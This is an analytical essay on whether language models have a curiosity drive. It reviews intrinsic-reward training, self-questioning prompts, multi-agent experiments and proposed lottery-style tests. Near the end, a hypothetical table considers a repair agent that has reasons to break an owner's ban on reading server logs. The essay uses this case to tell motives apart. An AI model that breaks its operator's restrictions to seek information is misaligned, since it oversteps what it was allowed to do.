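The constitution also plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, according to Askell and colleagues. Anthropic mentions training on similar documents.

Training a model on text that describes it as a lover of learning makes its curiosity harder to measure. The model will probably agree with "I find it fascinating to learn new information", whatever it does in practice. It may also learn from the same text to ask more questions. If its self-ratings and behaviour then match, they are not independent evidence of curiosity, because both may come from that text.

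Free exploration has the same problem. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic encourages the model to approach its own existence with curiosity and to explore what memory and continuity mean for something like itself. Several of the Claude agents that Szeider left without a task explored similar questions. Those runs took place in 2025, before this version of the constitution. But anyone who repeats them with a newer Claude will have to consider that the model learned to find these subjects interesting.

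A stated aim doesn't show that the training worked. Anthropic calls its own methods "imperfect and imprecise" and expects that parts of Claude's character won't fit the constitution's description. The most useful test would compare a model before and after character training on a behaviour the constitution doesn't describe, such as using up scarce steps to learn a useless fact.

### Rewarding improbable answers

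Another approach adds an intrinsic reward to training. Developers often train models to reason by giving them problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Models trained this way tend to settle early on a few familiar approaches, much as the small Qwen models became greedier after training on bandit games.

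Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to prevent this by adding a bonus for answers that the model itself considered improbable. Their measure is

B = −(average of ln p over all the tokens in the answer)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. The total reward is

r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × B)

Here r is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, κ limits the size of the bonus, α scales it, and ω fades it out during training. Dai and colleagues set κ to 3 and α to 1. The table uses an ω of 1 and, for simplicity, gives every token in an answer the same probability.

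| Answer | Probability of each token | B | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, familiar | 90% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Right, unusual | 60% | 0.51 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Wrong, familiar | 90% | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Wrong, unusual | 60% | 0.51 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

The reward is highest for an unusual correct answer and lowest for a confident mistake. The bonus stops growing once the typical probability falls below about 72%, so gibberish gets no larger a bonus than a mildly unusual answer. This limit is necessary because a model can raise its score on some easily computed measures of novelty by writing incoherently, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns.

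Dai and colleagues point out that the limit also keeps the reward for a wrong answer negative. But one of their training methods takes a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, seven familiar and one unusual. Without the bonus, all eight have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. With it, the formulas imply that the unusual answer scores about 2.6 and the others −0.4, so training makes the unusual wrong answer more likely. The scores would be almost the same if the bonus were a tenth of the size, so the limit doesn't keep the bonus's influence small. Making unusual wrong answers more likely may still be useful on a problem the model can't yet solve.

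### Disagreement and unfamiliar paths

Dai and colleagues tested a second kind of bonus. Some training methods use a critic, a network that reads a partial answer and estimates how well it will turn out. Dai and colleagues used up to sixteen critics and rewarded the model for writing partial answers on which their estimates differed. If four critics give estimates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the bonus before scaling and capping is the standard deviation, 0.32. If all four estimates are 0.5, the average is the same but there is no bonus.

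In theory, the critics disagree about unfamiliar answers because each was trained on a different sample of the data. The researchers' proof implies that the bonus should disappear if every critic is trained on all the data. In practice, the average score on four maths tests was 48.4% with sixteen critics trained on all the data and 48.6% with sixteen each trained on half. The method also averages the critics' estimates, which probably makes them more reliable, so some of the benefit may come from averaging rather than disagreement.

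With a single critic and no bonus, the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 46.5%. Under the method that compares groups of answers, the bonus for improbable answers raised the average from 48.2% to 50.6%. The gain on each of two 30-question competition tests was 2.5 points, which is less than one extra correct answer. Dai and colleagues report no margins of error.

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, rewarded paths of reasoning that the model had rarely taken. Their method, first called i-MENTOR and later IMAGINE, uses two small networks. One has fixed random weights and turns any answer into an arbitrary number. The other learns to predict that number from the answers the model writes during training. Its predictions are good for familiar kinds of answer and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the bonus is

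(prediction − fixed number)² / s

where s is a running estimate of how much these squared errors vary. Only wrong answers receive it, and the researchers add it after comparing the answers in a group, so that it never counts against an answer for being familiar.

The method helped a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model most on harder problems. In a game where four numbers must be combined to reach a target, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 47.4% across five runs. The researchers' headline gain of 22% on a 30-problem competition exam is a relative increase, from 9 problems solved (30%) to 11 (36.7%).

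Gao and colleagues also report that the prediction error fell more slowly with their method, which they take as evidence of more varied answers. But they had rewarded the model for answers with a high prediction error, so the slower fall mainly confirms that the training worked as intended. The answers also became longer, which could explain some of the gain in accuracy.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related method, CD-RLHF, for training on human preferences. In such training, a separate model learns which replies people prefer and scores each new reply. CD-RLHF adds to this score a second reward, weighted by a factor η, for reaching an unfamiliar point in the text. The model gets this reward only where it has just chosen a sufficiently improbable token. The aim is to make replies more varied without making them worse.

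These methods borrow the language of curiosity, and Dai and colleagues write of the model's "intrinsic sense of curiosity". In the older work on curious agents, an agent exploring a maze is rewarded for finding things it did not know about the maze, whereas these methods reward a model solving a maths problem when its own text is improbable or unfamiliar, or when there is uncertainty about where that text will lead. The model receives no new facts apart from the mark at the end. None of the methods rewards learning progress.

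Wang and colleagues object that it is hard to tell whether such methods succeed because the model behaves more curiously or because the extra signal makes training work better. The tests used by Dai and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues can't settle this, because they consist of maths and number puzzles, and a model could do better on all of them without becoming more likely to look up an answer it doesn't need.

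### Teaching a model to question itself

Wang and colleagues tried a simpler approach, which they call a chain of questioning. In one prompt, they told the model to think step by step. In another, they also told it that it was "a smart and curious student" and encouraged it to ask and answer its own questions while thinking, such as "What if", "Why" and "How". They tested the prompts on DetectBench, which requires piecing together clues hidden in long passages, and on a collection of maths problems.

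| Model and prompt | DetectBench accuracy | Tokens | Maths accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 38.2% | 156 | 59.5% | 149 |
| Step by step | 42.8% | 243 | 63.7% | 219 |
| Self-questioning | 45.2% | 476 | 65.8% | 416 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 64.1% | 285 | 68.2% | 173 |
| Step by step | 68.6% | 430 | 71.4% | 249 |
| Self-questioning | 70.3% | 601 | 72.1% | 452 |

Self-questioning did best every time, but it also produced the longest answers. On DetectBench, thinking step by step raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 4.6 points and added 86 tokens. Self-questioning raised it another 2.4 points and added 233 more tokens. A model told to keep thinking step by step until it had also written 476 tokens might have done just as well. Wang and colleagues also wrote a prompt that encourages the model to reflect and correct itself. That would have been a fairer comparison, but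 they don't report results for it on these two models.

They then trained three small models to reason in different ways. Each model first learned from worked examples and then practised on problems with a reward for correct, properly formatted answers. One version learned from plain reasoning and one from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which includes reflection and backtracking. The third learned from plain reasoning that GPT-4o had rewritten to include questions and answers. These are the DetectBench results, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

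| Model | Before training | Plain | Reflective | Self-questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 25.0% (115) | 48.3% (387) | 52.7% (490) | 58.5% (618) |
| Gemma3-12B | 48.7% (325) | 56.2% (549) | 55.8% (583) | 61.9% (716) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% (267) | 54.5% (511) | 56.4% (555) | 64.0% (633) |

Answer length could explain Llama's results. Llama gained 4.3 points per 100 extra tokens between plain and reflective reasoning, and 4.5 between reflective reasoning and self-questioning. Length explains Qwen's results less well, since Qwen gained 4.3 points per 100 extra tokens in the first step and 9.8 in the second. Gemma did slightly worse with reflective reasoning than with plain reasoning, although its answers were longer. So the content of the examples probably mattered too.

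However, the questions may not have caused the gain. GPT-4o was a stronger model than any of the three, and it had edited only the self-questioning examples. While adding questions, it could also have filled in missing steps or explained things more clearly. The researchers could test this by asking GPT-4o to rewrite the plain examples without questions, at the same length as the self-questioning ones. If that version did as well, the gain would be due to GPT-4o's other changes.

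Even if the questions help, the model generates and answers them itself, without looking anything up or getting information from anyone else. The practice stage rewards a question only if it leads to a correct answer. This self-questioning is a method of reasoning that resembles curiosity in form.

### Groups told to be curious

Questions can bring in new information when another agent answers them. In *CURIOUSTOGETHER*, Borah, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model discuss a task for two rounds before answering. All, one or none of the agents were told to be curious and ask questions. The researchers tested six fairly old models with 7 to 14 billion weights on eight tasks, and report that the groups told to be curious did better on seven.

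The table shows the average effect of those instructions. With eight comparisons, one may look significant by chance, so the researchers corrected the p-values in the last column for this. Values below 0.05 count as significant.

| Task | Measure | Change | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research hypotheses | Closeness to the original authors' idea (0–1) | +0.053 | < 0.000001 |
| Sharing out jobs | Assignments that avoid a gender stereotype | +14.9 points | < 0.00001 |
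| Codenames (word association) | Overlap with the right words (0–1) | +0.084 | < 0.006 |
| Stories | Distance from a reference story | +0.047 | 0.150 |
| Novel Concepts (finding what things share) | Accuracy | +4.1 points | 0.196 |
| CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | +1.0 point | 0.196 |
| ETHICS (moral judgements) | Accuracy | +0.4 points | 0.196 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | Accuracy | −0.8 points | 0.196 |

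Only three of the seven improvements are statistically significant. The ETHICS score may not have improved at all, because another passage in the appendix gives averages of 48.97% with curiosity and 49.39% without. The largest headline gain, 20.6%, is in how much the sentences within a story differ in meaning. Rambling could raise this score, but people who didn't know which groups had written which stories also rated the curious groups' stories higher, at 3.35 out of 5 compared with 2.93.

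The most striking result was a drop in stereotyping. Agents playing men and women had to share out four jobs, and the researchers counted how often all the technical jobs went to men and all the organising to women. This happened in 39.5% of cases when the agents weren't prompted to be curious and 24.6% when they were. But the curiosity prompt also told agents to be open to revising their views, to aim for a fair, well-justified consensus, and later to name something persuasive that another agent had said. The other agents had no such instructions, and asking for fairness could reduce stereotyping by itself.

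Borah and colleagues therefore ran a control in which both groups had the same instructions about fairness, evidence and revising their views. The only difference was that one group had to ask a question and the other had to review the reasoning without asking one. The control used two models and 60 examples per task.

| Task | DeepSeek 7B, with a question | DeepSeek 7B, without | Mistral 7B, with a question | Mistral 7B, without |
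|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding stereotypes | 60.9% | 59.8% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 26.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 66.0% |
| StrategyQA | 43.3% | 43.3% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| ETHICS | 60.0% | 63.3% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

In the main experiment, the curiosity prompt improved the stereotype score by about 5 points for DeepSeek and 11 for Mistral. When the other instructions were matched, the gains fell to 1.1 and 6.0, so at least part of the original effect probably came from the prompt's language about fairness and consensus. Borah and colleagues call the remaining stereotype effect significant but give no p-value. With 60 examples per model, gaps this small are hard to distinguish from chance.

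The other rows are hard to trust. Without questions, DeepSeek scored 13.3% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among five options would give 20%, and it had scored about 66% in the main experiment. Mistral scored 20 to 30% on ETHICS instead of about 56%. Something else seems to have gone wrong in those runs, perhaps in how the program read the answers. Mistral's 66.0% on CommonsenseQA is impossible with 60 test questions and doesn't fit the 6.7-point gain that Borah and colleagues report for that task. It should probably be 60.0%.

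A second control tested whether any kind of question would help. Agents got no curiosity prompt but had to ask one question to verify the group's reasoning. Stereotyped assignments rose to 49.4%, which is worse than with no questions. However, the prompt also banned questions about social roles, new perspectives and overlooked assumptions, so the agents couldn't raise the issues that would have helped. On Novel Concepts, accuracy was 41.9% with these checking questions, compared with 34.3% with curious ones.

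The quality of the agents' questions varied by task. When sharing out jobs, the agents nearly always asked about the case in front of them. In Codenames, they asked whether the clue was literal or metaphorical in almost the same words across hundreds of games. When they proposed research hypotheses, 72% of their questions were generic, but this was one of the tasks where the curiosity prompt clearly helped, so a group can evidently benefit even from generic questions.

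Borah and colleagues also tested two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion weights, and concluded that larger models benefit too. But their table pools the results with and without curiosity into one figure per model, so it can't show whether the questions helped.

### What remains afterwards

A prompt affects a model only while the prompt is in the context. Persona prompts can change a model's curiosity ratings, and the prompts in *CURIOUSTOGETHER* changed what agents said to one another, but neither changed the model's weights. Borah and colleagues write that prompting a model to act curious does not imply a stable internal trait. The effect can also be small while the prompt is present. In Engländer and colleagues' tests, telling an agent to be curious hardly changed how often it used a planted solution.

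Training changes the model's weights, so it could leave a lasting habit. But developers who use intrinsic rewards have a reason to remove them before training ends. When Dai and colleagues kept the bonus for improbable answers at full strength throughout training, the average score was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The model did best when they used a strong bonus early and then removed it abruptly. This suggests the bonus is mainly useful for finding good solutions, which the model then learns to repeat.

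Training on examples of curious behaviour, or on a description of a curious character, seems more likely to produce a lasting disposition. However, Engländer and colleagues tried to teach agents by example to investigate unexpected findings, and failed. To count as a disposition, curiosity would also have to appear in situations unlike the training. A model that has learned to write "What if?" in the middle of a maths problem may never do so in a conversation or while exploring a folder.

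Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the curiosity questionnaire and the behavioural tasks, and they also trained the same model to question itself. They could have checked whether the training made the model more likely to look up an answer by repeating the missing-letters task with the trained version, without the curious-student prompt.

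## How could one tell a drive from a learned pattern?

A drive can itself be a learned pattern, since almost everything a language model does comes from training. But a drive is broader than a habit such as ending replies with a question. It would appear in many situations, even when the model had to give something up to follow it. Some researchers look for a drive in how a system works, while others look only at what it chooses.

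### The case that agents only sample

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that today's agents "explore stochastically", meaning by chance, rather than out of curiosity. Raising the temperature, keeping the best of many answers or fetching documents changes a model's context or how the program samples from its output, but not the model's weights. In their view, an agent can see much of its environment this way without getting better at predicting it.

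They set five conditions for calling an agent curious:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Those predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions for how much they should improve its predictions.
4. The improvement outlasts the context in which it arose.
5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject that someone else has set. The fifth applies only to open-ended work.

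Their example is an agent studying a new material. An agent that only samples thinks up many hypotheses, tests them in an arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent maintains competing hypotheses, works out what each one predicts, and runs the experiment that best distinguishes between them.

Suppose the agent thinks impurities and crystal structure are equally likely to be the reason the material conducts electricity. It can measure the sample again, but the result should be the same under either hypothesis, so it would learn nothing about the cause. It can also purify the sample before measuring it. The purified sample has a 90% chance of no longer conducting if impurities are the cause, and a 10% chance if the structure is. Either result would raise the probability of one hypothesis from 50% to 90%.

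The agent's forecasts for each experiment meet the first condition, the shift from 50% to 90% meets the second, and choosing to purify because of that expected shift meets the third. The agent meets the fourth if it starts the next day's session at 90% instead of 50%, and the fifth if it came up with the question about conductivity itself.

Amayuelas and colleagues also propose a behavioural test for each of the first four conditions:

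| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Have the agent predict the result of an action before taking it, and score the prediction. |
| Update from interaction | Give observations to one agent but not to another, and check whether the first one's errors on new cases fall more. |
| Act to learn | Offer actions of similar value for the task. The agent should prefer the more informative one, and lose that preference when researchers switch off its curiosity signal. |
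| Retain the improvement | Clear the context but keep the saved memory. Predictions should stay accurate, and get worse if the memory goes too. |

The tests matter because the workings of many agents are hidden inside a neural network. Amayuelas and colleagues say that for such systems we should conclude that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", not that it is absent. This conclusion is much weaker than their main claim that current agents do not explore curiously.

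The conclusions are firmer for systems whose design anyone can inspect. Dai and colleagues' bonus for improbable answers fails the first condition because it depends on the model's own text and not on how the world responds. Agents that save notes on past failures change what they do next, but they don't choose actions in order to learn. WorldLLM, which keeps written hypotheses about its environment and revises them as results come in, meets the first four conditions without any change to the language model's weights.

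The leading models of late 2026 may meet some of the conditions too. GPT-6 Astra seemed to predict and update when it wrote and revised its program for a maze game, but it was trying to win, so the episode can't show that it was acting to learn.

### Can a fixed model learn?

One reply to this argument is that a fixed function can still learn. The UCB algorithm uses the same formula throughout a bandit game, but its estimates improve as results come in. In the same way, a language model can make better predictions as its context fills with observations, and some researchers describe this as a form of Bayesian inference.

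Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this. They grant that learning within the context can meet the first two conditions, but object that it does not by itself meet the third and fourth, because the agent still chooses actions to succeed at its task and loses what it has learned when the observations drop out of the context. The argument therefore no longer depends on the weights being fixed. The remaining dispute is about why the agent chooses its actions and whether the scaffold saves what it learns, and experiments can test both.

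Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, investigated whether a model that learns only from its context can supply a reward for curiosity. They trained a predictor for each environment and froze its weights. They then trained a second network, the policy, to choose what to observe. One of the rewards they gave it for an observation was

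sum over later observations of [log p(later observation, given the whole history) − log p(later observation, given the history with this one hidden)]

The reward for an observation is high if it makes later ones easier to predict. If one result raises the probability of the next two from 25% to 50% and from 40% to 80% (invented figures), the reward is 2 bits, one for each doubling. A random flicker on a television makes nothing else easier to predict, so its reward is zero.

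Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions can match the true gain in information in every environment. The mismatch arises because one state often affects the next. Seeing a ball at the top of a ramp makes its next position easier to predict, even for an agent that already knows how ramps work, so the reward rises although the agent has learned nothing new about ramps. When the result of each action doesn't depend on what came before, this error disappears, and the reward approaches the true gain as the number of later observations grows.

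They then trained policies in three settings of this kind: mapping an unknown function, breaking codes in the game Mastermind, and working out how potions transform stones. When part of the environment was random, policies rewarded for surprise did worse than choosing at random, while policies rewarded for improving predictions still did well.

Amayuelas and colleagues describe this work as a step towards the third condition that doesn't address the fourth. The work also shows that a learned pattern can be a way of acting to learn. After training, the policy's weights are fixed and it no longer needs a reward, yet it still picks informative observations in a new environment. Ordinary training might produce a similar habit in a language model, but the experiments don't show that it does, because they used networks trained for a single kind of environment. Elmoznino and colleagues also warn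 that large language models are often poor at matching their predictions to the evidence.

### Tools and training

Another reply is that agents with tools already interact with the world, since they run commands, see what happens and adjust. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that interaction is necessary but not sufficient, because the agent must also get better at predicting. As evidence, they cite Engländer and colleagues' finding that agents ignore solutions they come across. This evidence is indirect, since an agent could learn a lot about how a project works and still skip an odd file.

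A third reply is that reinforcement learning does change a model's weights in response to its environment. The answer is that earlier training may have produced a better agent, but it doesn't help the agent revise its beliefs about what it saw a moment ago. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that some methods narrow this gap, either by training a network to learn quickly in new situations or by updating its weights as it works.

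### Would people meet the conditions?

The five conditions come from reinforcement learning, and Amayuelas and colleagues call the category that the conditions define "computational, not behavioral". The conditions are useful for engineers, who might otherwise apply the word "curiosity" to any source of variety. They are too narrow as a general definition of curiosity, because they build the learning-progress theory into the meaning of the word. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (2017) treats learning progress as one special case, alongside novelty and the information gap. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* lists it as one of several factors that may underlie curiosity.

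People do not always explore in order to learn. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that people searching for money explored too much, and were drawn to new parts of the environment even when exploring didn't help. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Novelty is not surprise*, a preference for novelty explained people's choices better than a preference for uncertainty or surprise. Someone who seeks novelty will head for a place they have rarely visited even if they already know how to get there. But people can also track how much they are learning, according to a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues cited in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025). So human curiosity sometimes meets the third condition.

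The other conditions have exceptions too. A person can be curious about a celebrity's love life without predicting how the world will respond to their own actions. They can also be curious about the answer to a trivia question and forget it overnight.

The conditions can also give a different result from the standard test of non-instrumental information. In that test, a monkey gives up juice to learn early whether a random reward is coming, although this doesn't help it predict the next reward. An agent that cared only about learning progress would treat each result as noise, like the images on the noisy television, and give up nothing to see it. That agent could therefore meet all five conditions and fail the monkey's test. Another agent might pass the test without meeting any of the conditions.

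### A preference that costs something

*When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour* defines the state of curiosity as the intrinsic motivation behind non-instrumental information seeking. On the behavioural view, an agent has such a drive if it has a stable preference for knowing things and will give something up to satisfy it, regardless of how it produces its choices. Researchers attribute a drive to a monkey in the same sense.

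An experiment on people illustrates such evidence. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, had 40 people play lotteries that paid 20 cents or nothing at even odds. While they waited for the result, they watched five cards turn over, and they could choose whether the cards would reveal if they had won. Informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which came out of the prize if they won.

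People chose the informative cards in 44% of trials, and did so less often as the price rose. They gave up 2.9% of their available winnings. The preference stayed steady over seven blocks of trials. A formula that included a dislike of prolonged uncertainty fit the choices of 37 of the 40 people better than one that assumed they cared only about money.

These people can dislike uncertainty and still be curious, because both Berlyne and Loewenstein thought of curiosity as an unpleasant state that information relieves. Other motives, such as looking forward to a prize, are harder to count as curiosity. *Do you want to know a secret?*, by Embrey, Liew and colleagues, compares the role of disliking uncertainty with that of anticipation, which includes looking forward to a prize.

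People may also pay to feel sure that they have decided well, as Eliaz and Schotter found in *Paying For Confidence*. *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2020) uses this motive to explain why some participants would pay up to 300 tokens for information worth at most 150 to them.

A drive, in the sense of a disposition that shapes behaviour, doesn't require sentience. A common objection to attributing drives to language models is that they have no preferences at all. Cook, Modig and colleagues write in *What Do LLMs Want?* that models "don't actually want anything: they aren't sentient", though training gives them tendencies similar to preferences.

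Tagliabue and Dung, whose agents paid coins to enter rooms of letters, check whether a model's stated preferences match its behaviour. They argue that such tests are more likely to miss a real state than to give a false positive. For curiosity, a false positive seems at least as likely, because a model trained on human writing could learn from the same texts both to call itself curious and to choose as a curious person would.

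### One model, many characters

Persona prompts strongly affect curiosity ratings, which is evidence against an urge that appears whatever character the model plays. The model could still have a drive that belongs to its default character, or one that instructions can suppress.

There is some evidence that a model's default behaviour is more than one role among many. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared the neurons behind the values models express by default with those behind the values they express when prompted to. Some neurons contributed to both, but others to only one. Many of these neurons have no obvious connection to a value, so the evidence is weak. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for curiosity.

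Researchers could also test models with personas unrelated to curiosity. A model might, for example, use up to 4 steps to get a useless fact with no persona, 4 as a pirate, 3 as a train driver and 0 as "a human with no emotions". The similar results for the first three would suggest a disposition that persists across characters unless the prompt opposes it. If the model instead used 0 steps as the pirate and 9 as the train driver, the preference would seem to depend on the character. It might still be stable in the default assistant, which is the character most users meet.

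### A priced test for models

No one appears to have run a test like Bennett and colleagues' on language models. A version for agents could work as follows (all numbers are invented).

An agent has to repair a program in a limited number of steps. Before it starts, it plays 200 rounds of a lottery, each with a 50% chance of winning 20 extra steps. In every round it chooses between a blue signal and a green one. One reveals the result immediately, and the other shows a meaningless code. In both cases the official result arrives five messages later, and the agent has nothing to decide in the meantime. After the last round, a random draw selects one round whose winnings are added to the agent's budget, so early news can't help it plan.

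If an agent chooses the informative signal, the program deducts 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps, but only from a win. Because agents win half the time, a deduction of 5 steps lowers their average winnings from 10 steps to 7.5. The table shows how often four imaginary agents choose the informative signal, and the share of their average winnings that they give up across the four deductions.

| | Free | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | Winnings given up |
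|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 70% | 45% | 25% | 4.1% |
| Agent B | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 9.0% |
| Agent D | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5.6% |

Only Agent A behaves like the people in the lottery experiment. Agent B prefers to know, but not enough to give anything up. Agent C gives up the most, and its choices don't change with the amount it must give up. Agent D chooses at random, yet gives up more than Agent A and about twice as much as the people did, so the amount given up is poor evidence on its own.

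Agent C is a realistic worry. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models that could either answer a question themselves or give up points to use an expert's answer. At the largest deduction, even a correct expert answer scored less than the model's own wrong answer, but the models still asked for help in 21 to 94% of cases. Introducing a small deduction made four of them ask more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points.

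These models accepted high costs for information, but a failure to weigh those costs explains this better than extreme curiosity does. All seven could say which of two numbers was larger at least 98.5% of the time. But when they had to work out from the stated odds and costs which action would score higher, they were right only 58.5 to 69% of the time. The information also had a practical use, since the expert's answer replaced the model's own.

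Before running a test in which an agent must use steps to get a signal, researchers should check that it reliably chooses the option with fewer steps when two options give the same signal. They should also confirm that it will make an effort to save steps.

In other rounds, the agent could choose between two meaningless codes, one of which takes extra steps to get. If Agent A chooses that code in 20% of rounds when it takes 3 extra steps, then only about 25 of the 45 percentage points in its rate for the informative signal at 3 steps reflect an interest in the result. Agents C and D would presumably choose the code with extra steps as often as the informative signal, so none of their rate would reflect such an interest.

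### Ruling out other explanations

Wording can strongly affect a model's choices. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, described the same risky options in terms of what would be saved or lost. Without further information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. The lottery prompt should therefore describe the trade-off both as steps lost and as steps kept, in several paraphrases, and avoid phrases such as "find out", which invite curiosity.

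*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies a stricter rule, under which any sensitivity to format means that surface cues drive the choice rather than a preference. That seems too strict, because people also choose differently when the wording changes. A more reasonable requirement is that the preference for information keeps the same direction in every version and that its average size is well above its variation between versions.

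Position is easier to control for. Each signal should come first in half the rounds, and blue and green should each fill both roles equally often. An agent that always picks the first option will then choose the informative signal half the time at every price, as Agent D does.

Differences in confidence made the missing-letters task hard to interpret, but in a lottery the experimenter sets the uncertainty. The result carries 1 bit of information at even odds, but only about 0.29 bits when the agent has a 95% chance of winning. An agent that wants information should therefore pay more to see the result at even odds. If it pays the same in both cases, it may just have a habit of checking. Researchers should test whether the model understands the odds in a separate session, so that the questions don't prompt it to think about uncertainty while it chooses.

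To remove the appeal of good news, the lottery could hand out either a square token or a round one, each worth 10 steps. Because the tokens are equally valuable, anticipation of a win can't explain why an agent would still give something up to learn early which one it will get.

Imitation is the hardest explanation to exclude, since models' training data probably describes experiments in which people and animals give up rewards for useless information. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that people preferred one of two invented currencies of equal value. Of the simulated agents, 37.5% followed that preference when it cost them nothing, and 17% still did when it halved their expected winnings. A preference that weakens as following it means giving up more, like Agent A's, could therefore also be copied from people.

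The same study suggests that imitation depends heavily on what is in the prompt. When the prompt included a summary of research reporting that people strongly dislike losses, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.79 times as much weight as equal gains. Without the summary, the figure was 1.09, although this well-known idea very probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

Researchers could test for imitation by telling some agents that people in earlier experiments avoided early results, telling others that people sought them, and telling the rest nothing. If the agents' preference followed the report they were given, imitation would be the likely cause. A preference that stayed the same under both reports would be harder to explain as imitation. The test should also be disguised as a task unlike any published experiment, such as passing on an unopened parcel whose contents the agent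 can check first.

### From one test to a disposition

Even after a clear result in a lottery, researchers would have to look for the same preference in fresh sessions and in other settings, such as when an agent can use steps to read an irrelevant file or learn how a stranger's exam went. If several models were tested, those that gave up the most in the lottery should also tend to give up the most to read the file and learn the exam result.

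At least one of these settings should contain something to learn, because a fair lottery can't show whether an agent acts to learn. The agent could give something up to examine an unfamiliar machine that it will never use. Researchers would score its predictions about the machine before and after, then clear its context and score its predictions again when it has only its saved notes. This would combine the sacrifice that the behavioural view requires with most of Amayuelas and colleagues' tests.

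The remaining part of their third test, switching off the curiosity signal, requires finding it inside the network. You et al. used a method that might help. They took a model's internal activity on a question at one price or wording and inserted it while the model considered the same question at another price or wording. In 18 of 36 comparisons, swaps in both directions moved the model towards or away from asking for help as predicted.

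Similar swaps between rounds in which an agent buys information and rounds in which it doesn't might identify the internal states that increase its demand. If suppressing one of these states reduced the agent's spending on lottery results, files and machines without impairing its ordinary work, the best explanation would be a single disposition. If each kind of purchase depended on a different state, the agent would more likely have several habits that only look like curiosity when taken together.

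## What do the findings say about models' goals?

A language model may seek information as an end in itself, as a means to another goal, or as a routine that training rewarded. Most of the curiosity-like behaviour that researchers have recorded in language models fits the second or third explanation at least as well as the first. The difference matters for safety because each explanation predicts a different point at which the model will stop searching.

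### One search, three explanations

Suppose a shop's website keeps crashing, and an agent repairing it starts by reading the server logs, which record the site's activity. It might read them as a means, because it wants a working site; as an end, because it wants to know what has been happening on the server; or out of habit, because that step usually came first in its training. Its first few minutes of work look the same in all three cases, but changing the situation should distinguish them.

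| Situation | Means to the repair | End in itself | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site is working again | Stops reading | May read on | Finishes the routine |
| The logs can't help with the repair | Leaves them alone | Reads them if the cost is low | Reads them |
| The owner bans reading them, and they could help | Has a reason to break the ban | Has a reason to break the ban | Reads them unless training covered such bans |
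| The owner bans reading them, and they can't help | Has no reason to break the ban | Still has a reason to break it | Reads them unless training covered such bans |
| The agent already knows what they contain | Leaves them alone | Leaves them alone | Reads them |

A ban alone is a poor test, because an agent that cares about rules will obey it whatever its reason for wanting the logs. It becomes informative when the researcher also varies whether the logs would help. The last row is needed to distinguish habit from curiosity, which otherwise look much alike and can both persist when the information has no use.

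"Useless" must also mean useless for all of the agent's goals. An agent that expects more work from the same shop has a practical reason to learn how the server behaves, even after the repair.

What someone wants can differ from why they came to want it. Hunger evolved because eating keeps animals alive, but a hungry person wants to eat and may not be thinking about survival. Similarly, training could reward a model for reading logs because this leads to better repairs, and the model could come to seek the information for its own sake.

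### When does a system want something?

In most situations, it is reasonable to guess that an animal is trying to feed, flee, fight or mate. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), researchers still dispute which drives, if any, to attribute to language models. Part of the dispute is about what it means to want something.

Interpretationists judge by behaviour. On their view, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. This makes no demand for consciousness or intelligence, so very simple creatures can qualify. In 2025, Goldstein and Lederman wrote an interpretationist guide to the question *What does ChatGPT want?*

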